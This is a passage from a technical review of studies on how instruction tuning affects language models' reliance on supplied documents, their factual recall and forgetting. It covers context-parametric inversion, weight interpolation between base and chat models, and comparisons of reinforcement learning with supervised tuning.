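| WizardLM | Llama 2 7B | 73.8 → 92.5 | 82.9 → 83.1 | 34.1 → 34.4 | 5.78 → 6.23 |
| WizardLM | Llama 3 8B | 98.5 → 98.7 | 88.3 → 88.5 | 46.9 → 47.9 | 7.11 → 7.53 |

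The marker raised SQuAD scores in all nine cases, by 1.6 points on average, and QuAC scores in eight. Gains that consistent are unlikely to be chance. The hidden-sentence score rose in six cases, with large gains where ordinary tuning had done the most damage. DROP scores changed little. The marker can also lower other scores. Llama 2 7B tuned on ShareGPT lost 0.75 points on MT-Bench, and Llama 3 lost points on two of the three datasets. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model links the marker to other features of the marked conversations, such as their style, especially when few conversations are marked.

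The choice of tuning data mattered more than the marker. After ordinary tuning, Llama 2 7B found the hidden sentence 33.8% of the time with ShareGPT and 98.5% of the time with UltraChat, on texts of the same length. Meta's own chat version scored 82.6% in this setting. The gap between ShareGPT and UltraChat fits the explanation, because UltraChat has more context-dependent examples. WizardLM fits less well, because it has the most such examples, yet Llama 2 tuned on it scored only 73.8%, on texts a quarter as long. WizardLM's conversations average 484 tokens, compared with about 1,500 in the other two datasets, so a lack of long examples may matter as much as a lack of context-dependent ones.

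The experiment has some other gaps. Wang and colleagues argue that how much an example depends on context varies by model, because each model has learned different facts, yet they used scores from one tuned TinyLlama to mark the data for all three models. They also didn't try putting the marker on a random 10% of examples, which would show how much the selection matters. Someone also has to decide which prompts get the marker once the model is deployed. A company that always supplies documents could add it to every prompt, but a general assistant would need some way to tell which prompts need it.

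### Newer models and longer documents

Comparisons on longer documents give mixed results, and in some of them the chat model does better. *RULER* (2024) introduced a benchmark of 13 artificial tasks with prompts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The tasks include finding hidden items, counting frequent words, and answering questions whose answer is among distracting paragraphs. The researchers used each model's chat template if it had one. Like Wang and colleagues, they supplied the start of the answer, so wordiness and refusals affected the results less.

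Chat models sometimes answer from memory in these tests instead of using the prompt. When asked for the most common words in a long list, Mistral's instruct version sometimes answered with words like "the" and "a", which are common in English but not in the list. The base models may do this too, so this behavior isn't evidence that tuning caused the problem.

Google DeepMind tested the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 on RULER and on MRCR, another long-context benchmark. Each cell gives the base score, then the tuned score.

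| Test | Prompt length | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 32,000 tokens | 67.1 → 61.4 | 90.6 → 80.3 | 85.9 → 91.1 |
| RULER | 128,000 tokens | 51.7 → 46.8 | 80.7 → 57.1 | 72.9 → 66.0 |
| MRCR | 32,000 tokens | 44.7 → 49.8 | 59.8 → 53.7 | 63.2 → 63.2 |
| MRCR | 128,000 tokens | 40.6 → 44.6 | 56.9 → 49.8 | 60.0 → 59.3 |

The tuned version scored lower in eight of the twelve comparisons and higher in three. On RULER, all three sizes scored lower after tuning at 128,000 tokens, the middle one by 23.6 points. The 27-billion-parameter model improved on RULER at the shorter length, and the smallest model improved on MRCR at both lengths. These losses were less consistent than those on closed-book recall, where the tuned version of Gemma 3 was well behind at every size.

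Small differences on RULER mean little. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) describes the benchmark's coverage as narrow and its scoring as noisy, and points out that Llama 3.1 70B scores lower on it than the 8-billion-parameter version. The 12-billion-parameter base Gemma 3 model also scores higher than the larger one at both lengths. The 23.6-point fall is probably too large to be noise, but it comes from one model on one benchmark.

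A model's developers can sometimes identify which training stage caused a loss. In Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), post-training improved a 3-billion-parameter model at mathematics, coding and conversation but lowered its RULER scores. The team traced the drop to an earlier stage that trained the model on about 140 billion tokens of written-out reasoning. They also noted that their preference data stopped at 24,000 tokens, while the model was meant to handle 128,000. Averaging the final weights with those of an earlier version that was good at long contexts, in a ratio of nine to one, restored the RULER scores to the base model's level. Short training examples and long training on other material are more ordinary causes than a bias against the user's turn, and they could affect a model with any template.

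Whether a model starts as a base or instruct version may matter less once it is trained on the task itself. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach both versions to answer questions with a search engine. The instruct model did better early on, but the base model caught up and ended with equal or slightly better results. The instruct model probably led at first because it could already follow the required format, which the base model still had to learn. The paper suggests that the instruct model's prior knowledge may then have limited its improvement on questions that need several steps, but it doesn't test this.

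## Why can reliance on the prompt rise and then fall during tuning?

A document can contradict something a model knows, unlike a test sentence about sandwiches hidden in a long text. Goyal and colleagues found that during instruction tuning, models first become much more likely to follow the document in such conflicts, then gradually less likely, while their scores on ordinary benchmarks keep improving. The researchers call this *context-parametric inversion*. In their experiments, it came mainly from training examples whose answers the model could largely predict without reading the supplied text.

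### Measuring the rise and fall

They tuned three base models (Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B) for up to two epochs on three instruction datasets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca), and tested them every 50 steps. The main tests used three kinds of prompt that contradict known facts:

- **Altered biographies.** The team swapped names in biographies of 500 real people. In one, Enrico Fermi is born in Vinci and paints the *Mona Lisa*, and the question asks who painted it.
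- **Invented world facts.** ChatGPT wrote passages for 400 questions. One passage has Afghanistan moving its capital from Kabul to Herat after an earthquake in 2030.
- **Altered quotations.** The model has to end a famous saying with the wrong word, such as "heavy" after "Absence makes the heart grow".

A reply counts as following the prompt if it contains the prompt's answer, such as Herat. A separate score measures whether it contains the remembered answer, Kabul, so a reply that mentions both cities counts toward both scores.

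During tuning on TULU, a summary measure of Llama 2's context reliance across these tests rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. On the invented world facts, its reliance rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. Over the same period, the model's average score on four standard benchmarks rose. One of them, SQuAD, tests reading comprehension, so a general loss of reading ability probably doesn't explain the decline.

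Reliance on the prompt often peaked well before the end of the first epoch, when the model had not yet seen any example twice. Telling the model to answer only from the supplied text did not prevent the fall. Most of the experiments used LoRA, but tuning all the weights produced the same pattern.

Reliance on the prompt falls from its peak but need not end below its starting point. The tuned Llama 2 followed the prompt 35% of the time, slightly more than the 30% at the start, so this result doesn't show that tuning leaves a model less likely to follow a document than its base version. The 30% may also be too low, because the team put every question in the instruction template of the tuning data, which the base model had not learned. Part of the early rise may come from learning to answer in that format.

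Not every model shows a large rise and fall. In *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) tuned the newer Llama 3.2 1B and tested it on conflict questions from Goyal and colleagues. The model followed the prompt about 80% to 90% of the time throughout instruction tuning and preference tuning. Its reliance on the prompt may have declined slightly within that range, but it could not have fallen by 25 points, as Llama 2's did.

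During instruction tuning, however, the model came to favor passages that were short, fluent and similar in wording to the question. Preference tuning largely removed these biases in the 1-billion-parameter model but strengthened the bias towards similar wording in Llama 3.1 8B, which was tuned on different preference data. A steady average can therefore hide a change in the kinds of document a model uses.

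### Which training examples cause the fall?

Reliance on the prompt can rise and then fall even for facts that the tuning data never mentions, so competition from facts learned during tuning is probably not the whole cause. Goyal and colleagues removed the roughly 5% of Alpaca's examples that mention countries or their capitals, tuned Llama 2 on the rest, and tested it on passages that gave countries the wrong capital, such as Lyon for France. Reliance on the passages still rose and then fell.

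Reliance on the prompt fell in the same way after tuning on only the 30% or so of Alpaca's examples that come with a supporting text, and after tuning on SQuAD, where the answer to every question appears word for word in the passage. This suggests that too much practice at answering from memory isn't the only cause of the fall.

However, a training example can include a text without requiring it. If the question is which country Lionel Messi plays for and the text is an overview of his career, a model that has already learned the answer can produce it without the text. The reference answer can also make the text unnecessary, because during training the model is given all the earlier tokens of this answer when it predicts the next one. Suppose the text names a country and the task is to list its five top goalscorers. The first player listed reveals the country, so the model can predict the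 other four without using the text.

To find such examples, Goyal and colleagues removed the supporting text and measured how well the model could still predict the reference answer. They used *perplexity*, which for an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens and a question $q$ is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid q, y_{<i})\right).$$

Low perplexity means the answer was easy to predict without the text. Removing the 25% of examples with the lowest perplexity meant that context reliance barely fell after its peak. The same filter on SQuAD eliminated the fall completely.

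This is good evidence that predictable examples cause most of the fall. A smaller dataset can't be the whole explanation, because keeping only the examples with a text had already removed about 70% of Alpaca without stopping the decline. But the paper reports no run with a random 25% removed, and predictable answers may differ from others in other ways, such as length. Models tuned on the filtered data also scored lower on standard benchmarks than models tuned on the full dataset.

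Wang and colleagues attributed the chat template's effect on attention to a similar kind of example. Goyal and colleagues' test is more direct because they removed the examples and observed what happened.

### An explanation in two phases

If these examples pull a model towards its memory, why does context reliance rise at all? Goyal and colleagues answer this with a proof about a tiny network, a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Its input is three tokens, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital". The first is the context, which supplies the answer, and the others are the subject and the relation. The network scores every possible answer with a weighted sum,

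$$z = a_c\,v(c) + a_s\,v(s),$$

where $v(c)$ contains the scores that come from the context and $v(s)$ those that come from stored knowledge about the subject. The attention weights $a_c$ and $a_s$ add up to 1, because the proof starts with no attention on the relation.

The training data mix two kinds of example. In a *context-critical* example, the text says that someone called Emmy loved playing the violin, and the question asks what she played. Only the text can supply the answer. In a *non-context-critical* example, the text says the same of Einstein, and the model already knows it. Leaving out a constant, each example pushes attention towards the context by

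$$a_c\,a_s\,(1-p)\,(g_c - g_s),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives the right answer, and $g_c$ and $g_s$ measure how strongly the context and memory support it. The push is negative, towards memory, when memory supports the answer more strongly than the text does. It becomes small once the model is nearly always right.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers and one competing answer. Support for "violin" from the text is 4 in both examples, while support from memory is 0 for Emmy and 6 for Einstein.

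| Stage and example | Attention on the context | Probability of the wrong answer | Push towards the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, Emmy | 50% | 11.9% | +0.1192 |
| Start, Einstein | 50% | 0.7% | −0.0033 |
| Later, Emmy | 99% | 1.9% | +0.0007 |
| Later, Einstein | 80% | 1.2% | −0.0039 |

At the start of tuning, the model almost always answers the Einstein example correctly from memory, so that example has little effect, and the Emmy example shifts attention towards the text. Later, the model uses the text about Emmy so well that her example has almost no further effect. The Einstein example then has the larger effect and shifts attention back towards memory.

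Neither training example contains a conflict, but the shift matters when a prompt does. Suppose the passage favors Herat by 4 and memory favors Kabul by 6. The model then answers Herat with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(4a_c - 6a_s)}}.$$

With attention of 0.7 on the context and 0.3 on the subject, Herat leads by 2.8 − 1.8 = 1, which gives it a 73% chance. If attention returns to 0.5 on each, Herat trails by 1 and its chance falls to 27%, even though the model's stored information about Afghanistan hasn't changed.

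Two further results in the paper suggest that real tuning could strengthen this shift. Examples that ask for a known fact without supplying any text also push attention towards the subject. And if training can change the weights that store facts, the network begins to memorise that Emmy played the violin, so it gradually becomes able to answer her example from memory.

The proof makes the strong assumptions that attention starts out equally divided between the context and the subject, that the weights that store facts stay frozen, and that context-critical examples are at least as common as the others. It covers only the first two training steps and shows that the reversal happens at some learning rate, not at every one. That rate has to be high enough that the first step nearly exhausts what the context-critical examples can contribute. The proof doesn't establish that the many small steps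 of ordinary tuning would produce the same reversal.

Goyal and colleagues saw some sign of the same process in a real model. When they tuned it on Alpaca, its attention to the context, averaged over all layers, also rose and then fell. They make no causal claim, because a deep network copies information from the context into other tokens, so attention to the context tokens is only a rough guide to how much the model uses them. For large models, the filtering experiments are stronger evidence than the proof, which mainly shows that the mechanism is possible.

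### What do the remedies cost?

Many datasets don't separate the supporting text from the question, which makes predictable examples difficult to remove. Goyal and colleagues therefore tried two other remedies, but they describe the gains as limited.

One attempted fix was to add *counterfactual* examples, in which a passage gives a false answer and the model has to repeat it. Answering from memory doesn't match the target in these examples, so it no longer reduces the training loss. Adding them to Alpaca, at 10% of its size, clearly increased reliance on the altered biographies, which the examples closely resemble, but didn't help with the quotations. Adding them to TULU, at 1% of its size, made little difference to either.

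On Alpaca, the counterfactual examples also lowered SQuAD accuracy from 76% to 62%. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the added data discouraged answers that agree with known facts, as SQuAD's answers do. This explanation is not fully convincing, because those answers are also in the passages, so a model that followed passages more closely should still find them. Poor data could also have caused the drop. The added examples were made by automatically swapping names, which often misses some mentions of the original name. Goyal and colleagues built their own conflict tests partly for this reason. Training on passages that contradict themselves might make a model worse at reading, in which case cleaner examples would reduce accuracy less.

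*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) applies the same idea to retrieval-augmented generation. It adds ConFiQA, a set of questions with counterfactual passages, to the training data to make the model rely less on memory.

Goyal and colleagues' other remedy was to train only the query and key weights, which determine where attention goes. This is a narrower version of the attention-only training that Kaplan and colleagues used to protect old facts. Training only these weights raised reliance on the prompt in the tests with invented world facts, but not in those with biographies or quotations, and it could lower scores on standard benchmarks.

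Preference tuning can have a much larger effect if it directly rewards following the passage. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) tuned five chat models this way, using preference pairs from ConFiQA. On ConFiQA questions where the models gave either the passage's answer or the remembered one, the share of answers from the passage rose from 36–59% to 94–98%.

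Most of that gain did not carry over to a different conflict test, where preference tuning raised Qwen 2.5 1.5B from 55.8% to 64.6%. Instruction tuning that included conflicts reached 62.0%, compared with 58.3% for similar tuning without them. Five kinds of reinforcement learning raised the share by less than 4 points, although the basic version clearly improved the accuracy it was meant to reward. Preference tuning also hurt performance in some models. In Llama 3.2 3B, it lowered the F1 score on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, by 9.5 points.

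### Training with and without supporting texts

Lee and colleagues isolated the effect of supporting passages by training two versions of each of three base models on the same 29,000 instruction examples, one with relevant passages and one without. The table compares their accuracy when the test supplied passages. The last two columns cover one of the 11 datasets, in which the passages contradict known facts.

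| Base model | Average of 11 datasets, trained without passages | Trained with passages | Conflict dataset, trained without passages | Trained with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 | 59.2 | 54.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2 | 66.5 | 58.2 | 71.0 |

Training with passages raised the average by about 5.5 points, and by much more when the passage conflicted with memory. Not every score rose; Llama 2, for example, lost 9.6 points on T-REx, a dataset of short factual relations. The advantage also shrank as the number of retrieved passages rose towards 20. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that relies heavily on its prompt is more easily misled when many passages are irrelevant.

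The models also processed the prompt differently. In the version of Llama 3.1 trained with passages, attention was highest on the passage for 60.6% of the tokens it generated, compared with 23.6% in the other version. Adding a passage to the question changed hidden states much more in the version trained with passages.

When tested without passages, the models trained with passages did worse than those trained without them. To find out why, Lee and colleagues repeated the training with false facts. The models trained without passages memorised more of the false answers and lost more of their original knowledge than those trained with passages, which could take the false answers from the text.

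Supporting texts therefore seem to reduce how much a model memorizes during tuning. That limits damage from false or unfamiliar facts, but the model also learns fewer useful facts and gets less practice at answering without them. The comparison covers only two tuned versions, so it doesn't show that training with supporting texts lowered recall below the base model's.

What the model is trained to predict also matters. Lee and colleagues normally trained it to predict only the response. When they trained Llama 3.1 to predict the passages as well, its average score with passages fell from 61.5% to 55.9%, but its average without them did not fall. Predicting the passages probably led the model to store their contents.

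Including passages in half of the training examples gave the best balance in a single model. Using one model for questions with a passage and another for questions without averaged 56.7%, compared with 55.6% for a mixed model, which is a small gain given the work of maintaining a second model.

### Leaning on memory without recalling more

A model can start to answer "Kabul" when the passage says "Herat" without getting better at recalling capitals. In the worked example, memory favored Kabul by 6 throughout, and only the attention weights changed. Without the passage, the model is equally likely to answer Kabul before and after that change, because nothing competes with memory. Closed-book recall depends on the strength of the stored fact, while context reliance also depends on how much weight the model gives to a competing answer.

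Tuning can weaken a model's memory of a fact and still make the model rely on that memory more. Suppose tuning weakens the memory of Kabul from 6 to 5 but lowers attention to the passage from 0.7 to 0.5. The chance of answering Herat still falls, from 73% to 38%. So the same chat model could plausibly do worse on a closed-book test and also ignore documents more often. Context-parametric inversion can't explain the closed-book loss, though, because a closed-book test doesn't include a document.

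Gupta and Gupta found evidence for this separation in a real model. They took Qwen 2.5 1.5B's average hidden state when it followed the passage and subtracted its average when it followed memory. When they added the resulting direction to the hidden state, the model followed the passage on 56.9% of questions, compared with 46.0% for a random direction of the same size. Its closed-book answers changed little, so the intervention seems to have changed which source the model used without erasing what it knew.

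Subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. In a version tuned on conflict examples, it cut the rate of following the passage to 26.7%, compared with 67.2% for subtracting a random direction. This is weaker evidence of a shift towards memory, because subtracting the direction also produced more answers that didn't clearly choose either source.

### When is following the prompt the wrong goal?

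Training a model on either instruction following or faithfulness to a supplied text can make it worse at the other. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested both effects in *Dancing in Chains*. They first trained LLaMA-7B on question answering and summarisation with supporting texts, then on instruction data, leaving out examples with such texts. The model's instruction-following score, as rated by GPT-4, rose from 0.30 to 0.74. Its faithfulness on summaries and full-sentence answers, scored by a model that checks whether the text supports each sentence, fell from 0.82 to 0.55.

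Faithfulness fell substantially in short answers as well as long ones, so wordiness can't explain all of the loss. But the overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers barely changed, from 0.34 to 0.32. Some of the fall may therefore come from looser paraphrasing that the checking model wrongly marked as unfaithful.

In the opposite experiment, Wu and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B, a chat model, on tasks with supporting texts. Its instruction-following score fell by 37.9%. The score fell by 22.0% on a set of answers whose length had changed little, so shorter answers probably explain part of the loss.

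Training Vicuna on a mixture of the two kinds of data avoided most of the trade-off between following instructions and staying faithful to a text. Its instruction-following score was 0.79 originally, 0.49 after training only on tasks that include a text, and 0.75 after training on the mixture. Its faithfulness on summaries and full-sentence answers was 0.80 with the mixture, almost as high as the 0.82 it reached with those tasks alone.

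Even without a trade-off, the right source depends on the task. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) asked chat models to answer either from a passage alone or from their own knowledge, with the passage as a distraction. The table shows accuracy in percent for passages that agreed with what the model believed, passages that plausibly contradicted it, and passages that did so and also explained the contradiction.

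| Model | Source it should use | Passage agrees | Passage contradicts | Contradicts and explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Passage | 65.3 | 46.9 | 45.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Own knowledge | 62.6 | 40.5 | 29.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Passage | 78.8 | 63.0 | 61.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Own knowledge | 82.8 | 65.6 | 53.1 |

Both models sometimes used memory when they should have used the passage, and sometimes did the reverse. Training that increased context reliance on every task would probably reduce the first kind of error and increase the second. The drops in the own-knowledge task are somewhat hard to interpret because the comparison is with a passage that supports the right answer rather than with no passage.

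Explanations made a false passage considerably more distracting when the model should have ignored it. Sun and colleagues write that explanations helped when the model should have followed the passage, but in their figures, accuracy was slightly lower in all three models they list.

Following a false passage can be dangerous. One passage in their tests recommends treating a toothache with sandpaper and motor oil, and a model that repeated this advice would score well on a test of context reliance. Sun and colleagues also warn that a model that follows its prompt blindly may be more vulnerable to *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads.

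## How can the losses be reduced without losing instruction following?

Some remedies target a single cause. Self-distillation, for example, protects old facts while a model learns new ones, and counterfactual training data can make a model follow its prompt more often. Others act on post-training as a whole. Anyone with the weights of both the base and chat models can reverse part of the change between them, and a developer can replace some supervised training with reinforcement learning.

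### Reversing part of the change

*Weight interpolation* mixes the base and chat versions of a model:

$$W_\lambda = W_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,(W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{base}}), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

If a weight is 0.40 in the base model and 0.56 in the chat model, $\lambda = 0.5$ sets it to 0.48. The same calculation applies to every weight in the network and needs no training. $\lambda = 0$ gives the base model and $\lambda = 1$ gives the chat model.

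A mixture can do better than either original. Suppose the base model scores the right birthplace 2 points above its nearest rival, but scores answering the question 1 point below writing another question. In the chat model, the right birthplace trails by 1 point and answering leads by 3. (The numbers are invented.) If both leads change in proportion to $\lambda$, they are

$$\text{fact} = 2 - 3\lambda, \qquad \text{answering} = -1 + 4\lambda.$$

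Both are positive when $\lambda$ is between 0.25 and 0.67, so a mixture in that range answers the question and gets it right. Real networks aren't linear, so only testing can show what a given mixture does.

*Improving Instruct Models for Free* (İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested mixtures of the base and chat versions of 18 open models, in steps of one eighth. It reports average performance on 21 datasets with solved examples in the prompt. It also reports scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge model prefers a model's open-ended answers to those of a GPT-4 model, corrected for answer length. The table shows seven of the 18 models, and its last column compares the best mixture with the chat version.

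| Model | Base | Chat | Best mixture | Best $\lambda$ | Change in AlpacaEval win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 0.25 | −16.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | −15.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 0.625 | −0.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 56.6 | 53.3 | 58.6 | 0.25 | −6.7 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 62.5 | 63.1 | 64.1 | 0.625 | −5.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 57.6 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 0.5 | −6.5 |
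| OLMo 2 7B | 55.7 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 0.5 | −10.0 |

The base version beat the chat version in nine of the 18 models, but a mixture of the two beat both in 17. The exception was Mixtral 8x22B, whose base version did best. Across all 18 models, the median gain over the better of the two versions was 1.3 points. This figure is probably a little too high, because İrsoy and colleagues chose the best $\lambda$ on the same benchmark they used to report the gain. Still, chance is unlikely to explain gains in nearly every model.

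It is unclear how much of the gain comes from recovered knowledge. Only three of the 21 datasets (MMLU, TriviaQA and Natural Questions) test world knowledge without giving the model a document. Others cover tasks such as sentiment analysis and reading financial tables. Many are scored with F1, so a mixture can also score higher by giving shorter answers.

The mixture with the best benchmark score usually followed instructions less well, with a median loss of 6.5 points on AlpacaEval. A larger $\lambda$ often gives a better compromise, especially in large models. If the win rate is allowed to fall by at most 1% of its value, Llama 3 70B can gain 4.9% on the benchmark over its chat version. Its score is then about 70, higher than both its base and chat versions. Under the same limit, Llama 2 70B gains 5.9%, which leaves it just below its base version. Llama 3.3 70B gains only 1.7%, possibly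 because Meta had already averaged several versions of that model during training.

İrsoy and colleagues didn't test whether the mixtures still refuse harmful requests. Interpolation scales back safety training along with the other changes from instruction tuning, so anyone who deploys a mixture should check this. They also didn't test Gemma 3, the family with the largest known recall losses.

### Earlier work on averaging

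Model averaging was already a promising remedy for the alignment tax in 2023. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) instruction-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B and then trained it to increase its score from a reward model. In each round, the model generated several answers to every prompt and was trained on the one with the highest reward. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

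Lin and colleagues compared several ways to limit the losses, including early stopping, LoRA, distillation and penalties on weight changes, all of which lowered the reward somewhat. Averaging the weights from before and after the reward training gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others. On two of three benchmarks, it also beat mixing in pretraining data, even when the team used four times as much pretraining data as reward-training data. They note that this amount was still only about 0.01% of the full pretraining data.

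The best ratio differed between layers. Averaging only the lowest third of the layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores, perhaps because these layers hold basic language features that every task uses. Lin and colleagues therefore gave each third its own ratio. In Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model based on Mistral 7B, this raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 8.1% to 9.3% and reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9. These gains are small, and the starting point was an instruction-tuned model, so the results don't show how far averaging can close the gap to the base model.

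Averaging can also combine several models that are each tuned on part of the data. In *Disperse-Then-Merge*, Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024) divided about 326,000 instruction examples into four groups, tuned a separate copy of Llama 2 7B on each, and averaged the four copies. Averaging fully preserves a change that all four copies share but shrinks a change made by only one copy to a quarter of its size, so quirks of a single group of examples should mostly disappear. The total amount of training is about the same as usual, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than a single copy.

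The merged model scored higher than the ordinarily tuned model on all nine benchmarks, and the ordinarily tuned model scored higher than the base model on all nine. On MMLU, their scores were 50.4%, 49.7% and 46.0%, respectively. Merging therefore added to a gain here rather than repairing a loss. None of the nine benchmarks measures free recall of short facts.

Fu and colleagues argue that forgetting is probably not the main cause of the alignment tax, because mixing in an equal amount of pretraining text barely reduced the late decline in benchmark scores. That argument is weak because a sample of pretraining text covers few of the facts a model knows, so it could fail to protect the rest even if forgetting were the main cause.

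### Why learning from its own answers may disturb a model less

Supervised tuning can train a model on answers it would almost never give, because they come from another source. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, which researchers call *on-policy* data.

Suppose a model gives two acceptable answers probabilities of 30% and 10%, and wrong answers the other 60%. Reinforcement learning that rewards either acceptable answer only has to remove the wrong ones, which leaves 75% and 25%. Supervised tuning on a dataset that always uses the rarer answer pushes it to 100%. The size of each change, measured by the KL divergence from the old probabilities $\pi_0$ to the new ones $\pi$, is

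$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

which is 0.92 for reinforcement learning and 2.30 for supervised tuning. Both models now always answer acceptably, but the supervised one has moved much further from where it started.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proposed that this distance determines how much a model forgets. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using reinforcement learning or supervised tuning with dozens of settings for each. They measured forgetting as the drop in scores on six other benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. Those scores barely moved as the model learned the new task through reinforcement learning, but they fell with supervised tuning, most sharply after training on mathematics.

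Shenfeld and colleagues ran a cleaner test on a much smaller network. They first trained it to recognize both digits and clothing, then trained it only on whether a digit was odd or even, accepting any digit of the right parity as an answer. The KL divergence on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, compared with 71% in the language models. When they chose the correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions, supervised tuning caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on which answers a model is trained on than on the training algorithm.

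They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning finds the fully correct solution closest to the starting model. The proof uses the KL divergence above, but the best predictor in the experiments was the version with the two distributions swapped. Both versions gave similar results in the small network, so this gap is minor. However, the proof doesn't explain why a larger distance should damage unrelated knowledge.

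In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found an even larger difference between the two methods. The table shows the change in accuracy on the trained task, then the average change on other tasks. The answers used for supervised training came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Task trained | Model | Supervised tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | +25.2 / −27.8 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
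| Instruction following | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | +24.2 / −5.6 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | +11.1 / −38.5 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| MMLU | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | +9.4 / −14.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | +25.5 / −36.4 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | +10.4 / −29.2 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

The other tasks included two safety benchmarks, and further tuning often erodes safety behavior, so these averages don't measure lost facts. The size of the losses from supervised tuning also depends on the training settings. In one comparison, a tenfold lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model learned less of the new task.

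Removing the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model made little difference to forgetting in most cases, and a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm caused about as little forgetting. Chen and colleagues concluded that the on-policy data limited the forgetting. Generating fresh data at every step takes a lot of compute, so they also tried supervised tuning on correct answers that the model generated at the start of each epoch. This caused little or no forgetting and matched or beat ordinary supervised tuning on the new task.

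Chen and colleagues found that supervised tuning on the starting model's own correct answers caused a lot of forgetting, which is hard to reconcile with the theory in *RL's Razor*. According to its proof, keeping only those answers gives the fully correct distribution closest to the starting model's, so tuning on them should cause little forgetting. One possible reason is that the model trained on a limited sample, and repeated training on a sample can push a model well past the distribution the sample came from. Chen and colleagues also found that forgetting didn't always track the KL divergence.

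Reinforcement learning can still cause substantial forgetting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that accepts images, on five recent visual reasoning tasks in sequence. The model's average score on 11 general tests fell from 59.5% to 44.9% with supervised tuning, and to between 50.9% and 53.1% with three kinds of reinforcement learning. They argue that earlier studies used tasks that were too familiar or too narrow to reveal this forgetting.

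Their remedy identifies the weights that changed most during each task and penalizes changing them again in later tasks. With this penalty, the average score on the general tests rose to 64.3%, above the original model's. Protecting randomly chosen weights hardly helped. However, the method protects no weights during the first task, so it would have to be modified to protect pretrained facts from the first stage of post-training.

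Training a model on its own answers (on-policy data) probably reduces forgetting, but the reward and the length of training matter too. InstructGPT, Olmo 3 and the model that Lin and colleagues trained all learned from their own answers, and each still lost points on some benchmarks. A reward model that scores general helpfulness may move a model further from its starting point than a simple check for a correct answer does.

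### Rewarding a model for recalling facts

A developer can reward recall directly if a reward for mathematics does little to preserve it. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The model made eight attempts at each TriviaQA question, reasoning before each answer. An exact match earned 1 point, a longer answer that contained the right one earned 0.5, and anything else earned 0. Answers in the wrong format lost 0.1.

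The table shows accuracy in percent. For the first four question sets, another language model extracted a single answer from each reply, which counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. StrategyQA uses exact match. The middle column shows results after supervised tuning on reasoning that had led the original model to correct answers.

| Question set | Before | Supervised, own reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
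|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 63.8 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 30.7 | 31.5 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 25.5 | 26.0 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| StrategyQA | 71.5 | 72.5 | 74.5 |

Post-training can therefore improve recall as well as damage it. Some of the gain on TriviaQA may come from answers that overlap with the training questions, so the smaller gains on the other sets are better evidence of a general improvement, though the one on SimpleQA could be chance. Exact match on TriviaQA rose by 27.1 points, mostly because the answers were shorter.

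Ordinary supervised tuning on the TriviaQA answers, without real reasoning, did far worse. The tuned model got about 26% right, compared with 45.2% for the original model answering without reasoning. Some of the training answers were presumably new to the model, so interference from new facts could explain part of the drop, but Ma and Hewitt didn't test this.

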